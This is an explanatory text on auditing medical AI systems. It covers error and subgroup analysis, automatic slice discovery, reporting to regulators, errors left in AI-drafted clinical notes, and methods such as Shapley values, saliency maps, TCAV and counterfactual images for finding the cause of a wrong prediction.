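With these scales, a potentially fatal error that happens once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a harmless error that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Few doctors would consider the two equally urgent, so a team using the ranking should also look at severity separately. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. It is meant to help the team decide what to investigate first and to provide a baseline for the next audit. They also acknowledge that this kind of analysis can miss risks and that different teams may get different results.

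### Collecting the materials

The auditor next gathers the data, the model and the results of earlier tests. The training data are a lower priority, because a model's errors on them are a poor guide to its errors in use. A neural network can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones. A description of the training data is more useful, because it can show which kinds of patients were scarce.

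Companies rarely let hospitals see a model's code and weights. Liu and colleagues argue that an auditor can get most of the benefit of that access by submitting new cases and receiving the model's outputs, and that developers should provide a way to do this. Otherwise, a hospital can study only the predictions it happened to save.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who audited the hip model, also led the study of its accuracy. Her access included the model, its design documents, the test X-rays and a saliency map for each. A hospital that audits commercial software with its own staff is likely to have much less access and should expect slower progress.

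For an auditor, the correct answers needed to check a model's predictions can be harder to get than the model itself. In a research study, experts decide whether each patient had a fracture, but in daily work nobody does this for every case. Liu and colleagues suggest using substitutes, such as registers of adverse events and feedback from users, provided that the auditor states their limits. These substitutes are weakest for errors that nobody noticed.

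### Reading the errors

Testing begins with exploratory error analysis, in which auditors examine every known false positive and false negative for shared features. They also look for surprising errors, meaning mistakes that a person would be very unlikely to make. Comparing the errors with correct cases helps, because a feature that appears in half of the errors means little if it also appears in half of the correct cases.

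Oakden-Rayner found that the hip model had missed an extremely obvious fracture. It had also made a cluster of errors in patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease, which enlarges and deforms bone. Nobody had labelled these patients in the data, so the audit team labelled every abnormal hip. The model's error rate on these hips was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

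The two findings call for different responses. Hospital staff can recognise Paget's disease and have a radiologist read those X-rays without the model. They can't make a similar rule from a single missed fracture that any doctor would have seen, because nothing about the patient would have warned them. But the miss does show that the model's errors differ from people's, so staff can't assume that an easy-looking X-ray is safe to leave to the model.

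Liu and colleagues consider saliency maps and feature attributions weak evidence of risk on their own but useful for suggesting what a group of errors has in common. For example, an auditor with 40 maps might see that 30 of them highlight the same type of metal implant.

### Testing subgroups

Subgroup testing measures performance separately for different kinds of patients. Some groups are defined by information that studies usually record, such as age, sex, ethnicity and hospital. Ting and colleagues tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease on ten separate sets of patients, and Liu and colleagues reproduce the results. Specificity ranged from 73.3% in two groups from Singapore to 92.2% at an eye hospital, so people without the disease in those two groups would have been more than three times as likely to get a false alarm as those at the eye hospital.

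Other groups come from knowledge of the task and are often unlabelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the model had partly learned to detect the treatment. It performed worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed.

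This is called hidden stratification, when the average hides a group in which the model performs much worse. Suppose a model detects 180 of 200 patients with a disease, a sensitivity of 90%. An auditor then separates out 20 patients who have had previous surgery.

| | Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous surgery | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| No previous surgery | 180 | 168 | 12 | 93% |
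| Total | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The surgical patients make up a tenth of the total but account for two-fifths of the missed cases. The 90% also depends on this mix of patients. In a hospital where half of the patients with the disease had had surgery, the same model would detect only about 77% of cases.

With only 20 patients, the 60% is imprecise. The usual 95% uncertainty range is about 39% to 78%. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. If the model's true sensitivity in surgical patients were 90%, the probability of its missing 8 or more of 20 would be:

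P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8 to 20, ≈ 0.0004

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from 20. A result this bad would occur about once in 2,400 tests.

A smaller gap would be much less convincing. If the model had detected 16 of the 20 surgical patients, its sensitivity would have been 80%, which sounds worrying beside 90%. But a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would do that badly or worse in 13% of groups of this size. An auditor who tested 20 separate groups would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one such result, even if the model worked equally well for everyone:

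1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94

Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to check in a larger sample. This check matters even more when the auditor finds the group by reading the errors, as happened with the abnormal hips. The calculation above assumes that the auditor chose the group in advance. An auditor who picks a group because it contains many errors will find a high error rate whether or not the weakness is real, and can only tell which by testing the model on new patients.

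Small groups can also hide a weakness. If the model's true sensitivity in some group is 60% and the test includes only five patients with the disease, the model has about a one in three chance of detecting at least four of them and appearing to perform reasonably well.

To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 90 patients who have both the disease and the feature in question. A hospital that sees one such patient a week would take almost two years to collect them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists auditing subgroups when labels are late or scarce among the field's unsolved problems. Hospitals could pool their cases, but they would need to save the same details.

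Published studies are unlikely to fill the gap. In the review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that most of the available studies used small, similar groups of patients and did little subgroup analysis.

### Automatic discovery of error groups

An auditor can test only the groups that somebody thinks of. Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups of similar cases in which a model often fails. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends one of these methods, Domino, to use X-ray images together with radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each image. The extended method needs the correct answer for every test case, but it doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier.

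The program works in five steps.

1. It runs the classifier on a set of labelled X-rays and saves each prediction.
2. It uses a separate neural network to turn each image, its report and its technical data into lists of numbers. Similar cases get similar numbers. It joins the lists and compresses them.
3. It sorts the cases into at most five groups whose members resemble one another and also share the same combination of correct answer and prediction.
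4. It compares the words in the reports and technical data of a failing group with those of correctly classified cases of the same disease. Words that are much more frequent in the failing group become candidate explanations.
5. It checks whether each candidate word also matches the images in the failing group better than it matches the correctly classified ones.

The sorting in step 3 looks for the groups that maximise this quantity:

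L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

For each case i, u is the compressed list of numbers, y is the correct answer and ŷ is the prediction. Sⱼ is group j. The term with u rewards groups whose members look alike, and the terms in square brackets reward groups whose members have the same answer and the same prediction. A higher γ gives more weight to shared mistakes and less to similar appearance. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit set γ to 10.

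To test whether the program could find faults, they deliberately trained three kinds of faulty classifiers on a public collection of chest X-rays.

- A pneumothorax classifier learned from data in which tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without the condition.
- A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few side-view X-rays of patients who had one.
- A third classifier, which detected abnormal findings, learned from frontal X-rays on which 30% of the positive labels were wrong.

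The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. They measured how many of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group belonged to the group with the planted fault. They compared this share with a baseline, the planted-fault group's share of all the classifier's errors without any sorting.

| Information used | Misleading devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
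|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Technical data only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Image and technical data | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and technical data | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| All three | 57% | 74% | 51% |
| Baseline: all errors, unsorted | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Sorting helped most with the rare side views. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the technical data include the X-ray's view, so the program already had the answer. The gain over the baseline was modest for misleading devices, and only three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline for wrong labels. Using all three sources was never the best option, so adding more information did not reliably help.

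These figures also slightly overstate how well the method works. For each run, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit reported the best of the groups, which they could identify because they had planted the fault. A hospital auditor wouldn't know which group was right and would have to examine them all. The fault was also easier to find because cases with it made up 20% of each test set. With wrong labels, raising that share to 30% improved the results considerably, which suggests that the program would perform poorly on a fault that affects 2% of patients.

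The words were often more useful than the groups. The words for misleading devices included "tube" and "line", and the top word for side views was "lateral". The top word for the wrong labels was "portable", which fit the frontal images with the bad labels because staff usually take portable X-rays from the front. But in a real hospital, portable X-rays also tend to be of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. An auditor who saw only the word "portable" couldn't tell whether the problem was the view, the machine, the severity of illness or the labels, and would have to test each possibility.

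### From findings to a decision

In reflection, the last stage of the audit, the team compares the results with the intended use and decides whether the system can stay in service. In the hip audit, the team recommended further monitoring of false positives in deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed the failure mode, the hospital could exclude patients with deformed hips from the model's intended use. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding patients can create a second tier of care, so a hospital has to make sure they get an equally good reading by other means.

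They also want teams to report errors to regulators, including near misses in which staff caught the mistake in time. Another hospital may use the same model without a radiologist who checks every image, and the same mistake could injure a patient there.

### Reporting to regulators

The law requires reports of only some errors. In the United States, the FDA's Medical Device Reporting rule requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. The FDA has long published such reports in its MAUDE database. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. In Britain, clinicians and patients can report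 device problems through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

These rules are better suited to a broken pump than to a wrong prediction. When a model fails to flag a patient who then deteriorates, the decline looks like the normal course of the illness, and nobody may suspect the software. The rules also don't cover decision support that falls outside the legal definition of a device. And because incident databases don't count correct predictions, they can't be used to calculate how often a model fails.

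### Hazard logs in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require a hazard log, a safety case and a process for managing incidents once the software is in use. The hazard log lists the identified dangers, the measures that control each one and the supporting evidence. The safety case is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

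Hospitals should use their record of errors to update the hazard log, which lists what might go wrong. For example, a hospital that discovers a 50% error rate in deformed hips should add it to the log as a hazard. A hazard that staff have listed but never checked is also a good candidate for the next subgroup test.

The standards date from a time when software followed fixed rules and gave the same answer to the same input. Gigiu points out that they don't define what evidence an AI system should provide about its reasoning or about changes in its behaviour. He proposes using explanations as this evidence. Rankings of the most important features would go into the hazard log to help identify dangers, and staff would watch for changes in the rankings once the system is in use.

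The proposal's worked example is a simulated sepsis alert, so it doesn't show how well the idea would work in a hospital. The proposal could also do harm if safety officers accepted rankings from an unfaithful method, because those rankings could make an uncontrolled hazard look controlled.

### Who reports errors after launch

Clinicians take part in developing AI tools more often than in checking them after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a study may not mention an arrangement that exists. Still, since none of the 12 mentions one, such oversight is unlikely to have been a prominent part of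 the work.

Voluntary reports tend to decline over time. Yuksel's hospital tried its assistant for a month with 28 physicians, then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The volume of feedback fell compared with the pilot. Some of the fall may reflect satisfied users, but Yuksel concluded that routine use discourages reporting and that hospitals need automatic monitoring as well. A drop in complaints is therefore not reliable evidence that the assistant has improved.

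Clinicians also need to know that someone will act on a report. Agyei proposes assigning responsibility for investigating incidents, informing patients and offering them redress, but notes that the law doesn't yet impose all of these duties.

### Errors that reviewers leave in AI-written notes

Notes drafted by language models seem to offer an easier source of error reports, because each correction a clinician makes is already a record. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a 2026 study, found that edits follow patterns. Clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details. They also turned paragraphs into lists, moved information to other headings and cut repetition. A hospital therefore has to separate corrections from changes of style before it counts errors.

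The larger difficulty is that clinicians don't correct every error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026, medRxiv) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to conventional discharge documents or ones drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

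The difference makes sense because an invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like ordinary medical prose. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the errors that doctors missed were probably minor. Missed errors might be more serious in a department where the abbreviations include drug names.

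A developer who grouped these errors by reading the edits would see only 24 of the 44, and 18 of those 24 (75%) would be unsupported statements. The developer would wrongly conclude that the model made three times as many unsupported statements as wrong abbreviations, when it made 22 of each. After review, 16 wrong abbreviations and 4 unsupported statements remained in the final documents, so the abbreviations most needed attention even though they appeared less often in the edits.

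Omissions are probably even rarer in the edits. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions are also common. In Kornblith (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, left out relevant clinical information, 42% contained invented information and 10% contained inaccuracies.

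Kornblith also recorded where in the summary each error occurred. Invented and inaccurate statements were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Doctors can use a record like this to see which paragraph to check against which source, and developers can use it to investigate similar errors as a group.

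Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final documents to find errors that survive review. This works for known kinds of error, such as wrongly expanded abbreviations, which can be checked against a list of correct expansions. To find unknown kinds, a hospital needs someone to check a random sample of final notes, including unedited ones, against the patient's record or the recording of the consultation.

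## Finding what in the input caused a wrong prediction

A log of errors may show that a model often fails on a certain kind of image, but not why. An investigator can look for the cause by taking one wrong prediction from the log, changing part of its input and running the model again.

### Change the input and run the model again

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the saved input through the same version of the model and check that the wrong output comes back. If it doesn't, the saved record is incomplete or the fault is in other software.
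2. Write down a suspicion that could turn out to be false, such as "the ink beside this mole raised its cancer score".
3. Change only the suspected part and run the model again.
4. Make a similar change to a part that shouldn't matter, such as covering an equally large patch of bare skin. Any edit can disturb a model, so the suspected part has to make more difference than this one.
5. Repeat both changes on similar cases, including some that the model got right.

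Investigators often stop at step 2. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) points out that researchers commonly call a heatmap "the explanation", although it is only a measurement, and that they rarely test the explanation they draw from it. An investigator who sees a coloured patch and concludes that ink caused the error still has only a hypothesis.

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested that hypothesis directly. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with a surgical pen, then cropped the ink out of the pictures. They ran all three sets through a neural network with European approval as a medical device. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

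| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles called melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The ink added 41 false alarms, and differences between patients can't explain them because the moles were the same. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than remove the ink. It may also have removed distracting skin or made the mole larger in the frame. An investigator who compared only the marked and cropped images would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

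Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a measure that suits step 5. They take images that a model does not assign to a particular class, add the suspected signal and count how many move into the class:

spurious score = images that move into the class ÷ images outside it before the change

Without ink, the skin model classified 91 images as not melanoma (90 moles and one missed melanoma). Adding ink switched at least 42 of them to melanoma, which gives a score of about 46%. Adebayo and colleagues consider a model dependent on a signal if this score is above 85% and normal if it is below 10%. The skin model falls between these thresholds, so ink doesn't explain every false alarm on an inked mole. As many as 17 of the 58 false alarms could have occurred without ink, and the investigator has to rerun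 each case without it to identify them.

### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

An investigator often doesn't know at first which input to suspect. When a model uses named measurements, feature attribution can suggest where to look. Many attribution methods are based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In a risk model, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk.

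Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. A patient has a fast heart rate and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Lactate alone would raise the risk to 20%, heart rate alone to 14%, and both together raise it to 34%. Together they add 24 points, which is more than the sum of their separate effects, so it isn't obvious how to divide the increase between them. The Shapley method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes.

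| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Heart rate first | 34 − 14 = 20 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

Lactate gets 15 points and heart rate gets 9, which together make up the full 24. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output with only that group in place. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. The second is how much the output changes when i is added to the group. For lactate, the groups are the empty one and heart rate alone, each with a weight of one half.

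Correcting the lactate value may change the predicted risk by a different amount than the 15 points attributed to it. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and this patient's lactate is really at the baseline, the correction will lower the predicted risk from 34% to 14%, a drop of 20 points. Investigators can use the attribution to choose which value to check first, but they have to rerun the model to measure the effect of correcting it.

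Attributions can also mislead because most models need a value for every input. To calculate the risk from lactate alone, the software has to fill in the other inputs, such as heart rate, using values from an average patient or from many past patients. As with logistic regression, the choice of comparison patients changes how much credit each input gets. Mixing values from different people can also create impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic. The model's output for such a patient is weak evidence of how it makes predictions for real ones.

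Credit also spreads across related measurements. If a model uses oxygen level, oxygen flow and breathing rate to detect the same lung problem, each may look unimportant even though together they determine the score. Finally, a model with 31 inputs has more than 2 billion possible groups of inputs, so SHAP, a widely used method, approximates the Shapley values for most models, which adds some error.

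### What a saliency map calculates

An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, far too many for the full Shapley calculation. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, or how much the model's score S for a diagnosis would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. The gradient can be misleadingly small when the model is already almost certain. If a fracture is so obvious that slightly changing a pixel doesn't affect the score, the map may be faint where the fracture is.

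Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and adding up the gradients as the real image gradually appears:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The first term creates a different problem. When the baseline is black, black pixels get no credit because they are identical to it. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so the map can leave out the air around a collapsed lung even if the model relied on that area.

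Grad-CAM works further inside the network, where each of many filters produces a coarse grid showing where in the image it responded. As Murtaza (2026) describes in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, the method calculates how strongly the diagnosis depends on each grid, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and keeps only the positive values. The final grid often has only 7 by 7 cells stretched over the whole image, so a single cell often covers several structures.

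Another method, occlusion, applies the change-and-rerun procedure across the whole image, covering one patch at a time with a grey square. But the model may not have been trained on chest images with grey squares, so its prediction may change because of the square itself.

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so their maps should differ from those of properly trained networks.

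Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the model's weights were made random. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines of objects without using a model. On a chest X-ray, outlines of the lungs and heart would look sensible to a radiologist even if the model were useless.

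In the integrated gradients map of one test photograph, a bird remained recognisable after several of the model's layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could have missed the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result for guided backpropagation depends on the images and the task. It tested methods on pictures built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed the modified checks. A hospital should therefore test a method on its own kind of images before relying on its maps. Even a method that passes can highlight the wrong place, because the checks show only that the map depends on the model.

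### Testing a concept

A saliency map shows locations, but with a method called TCAV, an investigator can test whether a concept such as "ink" affects predictions wherever it appears. The investigator collects some images with ink and some without. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal values, which gives a direction in those values that corresponds to ink. The software then calculates the share of melanoma images whose melanoma score would rise with a small step in that direction.

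The direction's accuracy depends on the examples used to compute it. If all the inked photographs came from one clinic, the direction may represent that clinic's camera as well as the ink. TCAV also can't detect a concept unless someone thought to collect examples of it.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that reduce this second problem by searching for unusual explanations or unusual patterns in the model's internal values. An investigator can use a suspicious pattern to find more images that contain it, then use those images to define the pattern more precisely. The paper applies an extended version of this process to four medical tasks. A person still has to judge whether an unusual pattern is a fault or a real sign of disease.

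### Signals that nobody suspects

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal faults that an investigator doesn't suspect. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create faults, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty. They then compared the resulting models, which relied heavily on the added signal, with normal models.

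When a test image contained the tag, the saliency maps usually highlighted it. For hand X-rays, their average similarity to a perfect map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which didn't use the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence on its own that the tag caused the prediction, and the investigator has to remove it and rerun the model to check.

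None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, and was less likely to wrongly flag a normal model. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it.

An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity between maps from faulty and normal models was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps didn't give a reliable warning. The lower scores show that the maps differed, but a real investigator has no normal model for comparison, and a difference wouldn't reveal its cause.

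They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of these people had trained a model before. The table shows their median answer for faulty models, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Not warned about possible signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 3 | 2 |
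| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants less enthusiastic about the faulty models, but only those given both a warning and TCAV results tended to reject the models. Radiologists might notice more in an X-ray than these participants noticed in pictures of dogs, but they couldn't see a cue that is invisible to people.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure the same ability and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations do contain information about unsuspected signals. Software might be able to use that information, but people looking through the maps often can't see it.

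Cues that people cannot see are a practical problem in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Earlier work by the same researchers compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race, and found that models for detecting the disease on brain scans used cues related to those characteristics. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also changes the suspected regions within a trained model to see whether its performance changes. Both approaches help when nobody can see the cue, but the investigator still has to choose which characteristic to test.

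### Hospital and scanner cues in chest X-rays

Researchers found the best-known medical cases by comparing hospitals as well as by using maps. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

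They trained a neural network on images from both places and tested it on new ones.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the mixed images, much better than on images from either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within that hospital, so part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

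To confirm this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 at the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease thus raised the network's AUROC at its own hospitals but lowered it elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the large drop is hard to attribute to chance.

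Finding what in the images revealed the hospital was harder. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the picture to show left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average. An investigator who covered only the marker would have left dozens of other clues, and might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the hospital.

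A network can find such cues within a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, one correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays was taken on a ward or in the emergency department. The researchers looked through the images and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have predicted pneumonia more accurately by recognising the scanner.

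Early COVID-19 detectors had an extreme form of this problem. Few images of the new disease existed, and developers often took images of patients with and without it from different collections. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a model like those in published studies and made small variations on it. They audited hundreds of models and saw performance fall on new datasets, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Using explanations of the models' predictions, they found that the models relied on features other than disease, such as markings on the images.

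Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose such a cue, because some cues would work just as well there, as DeGrave and colleagues point out. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scans will seem accurate everywhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that ordinary test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

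Explanations helped DeGrave and colleagues identify the particular cues, but the researchers already strongly suspected a problem because they knew how developers had assembled the data. The 2022 experiments with planted faults suggest that a team without such a suspicion could look at the same maps and find nothing wrong. The study therefore supports a more limited claim than its conclusion that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

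### Generating a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image can show which feature of an image a model responds to, as well as where it is. A second neural network alters a real photograph so that the classifier's answer changes, while leaving most of the picture the same. If the answer for a mole changes from "harmless" to "melanoma" when its edge is made more ragged, the classifier may be relying on the edge's shape, whereas a heatmap would only have marked the edge's location.

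DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Dermatologists compared the altered versions and described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists also use, such as patterns of pigment in the mole, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

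Colour balance depends partly on the camera and lighting, so the same mole could get a different result in another clinic. A developer can test for this by changing only the colour balance of existing photographs, then correct the model if necessary. According to Stanford HAI, the approach could also work in radiology and pathology.

The network that generates the images can introduce errors. It may both darken the mole and redden the skin, although the classifier responds to only one of these changes. Murtaza adds that many different alterations can produce the desired answer, so a loosely controlled generator may introduce irrelevant ones. Methods that paste in a patch or make the smallest possible change may instead produce an image that doesn't look like a real scan. The investigator should therefore make each named change separately in real images. Doctors may also fail to notice a change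 that matters to the classifier, especially if it is spread thinly over the whole picture.

### Written reasons from language models

When a language model gives a reason for its answer, an investigator can treat that reason as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a model advises against a blood thinner and cites the patient's low platelet count. The investigator replaces the count with a normal one and asks again. If the advice changes, the count mattered. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the count, or another fact, such as recent bleeding, may have been enough to produce the same advice. Changing both facts together can separate these possibilities.

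The investigator can also test the chain of thought by inserting a mistake into it and letting the model continue. If the answer rarely reflects the mistake, the written steps probably have little influence on the answer. The test requires the full chain of thought, which some products hide, as Lack and colleagues note.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator has to run the original and changed versions of the input many times and compare how often the error appears.

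### Images in language models

Some language models accept images as well as text, and a hospital might ask one whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the part of the image that led to such an answer. They needed to know the right region in advance, so they began with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around each finding.

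The researchers kept a case only if it passed three checks. The model had to answer correctly. Its answer had to change when image-editing software removed the finding from the box, and stay the same when the software altered everything outside the box. Across six models, 3,940 cases remained.

The researchers measured how well each attribution method's region matched the experts' box. The score is the area that the two share, divided by the total area that they cover together. These are the average scores for direct yes-or-no answers on three public collections:

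| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

None of the 11 existing methods was reliable. Gradient-weighted attention, one of the better performers, covered nearly all of each box, but only by highlighting far too much of the image. Adjusting the cut-off for what counts as highlighted helped three of the methods, but their average scores reached only about 26%, compared with 38% for MedFocus.

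MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It finds 11 named parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the heart's outline, then blacks out one part or a combination at a time. It doesn't ask the model for a new answer. Instead, it measures how much less likely each word fragment of the original answer becomes:

Δ = Σ max(0, log p(fragment | original image) − log p(fragment | altered image))

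The part with the largest Δ is the suspected cause of the wrong prediction. As a check, the researchers blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere in the image, and the probability of the original answer fell much less. If no part makes enough difference, MedFocus reports the whole image.

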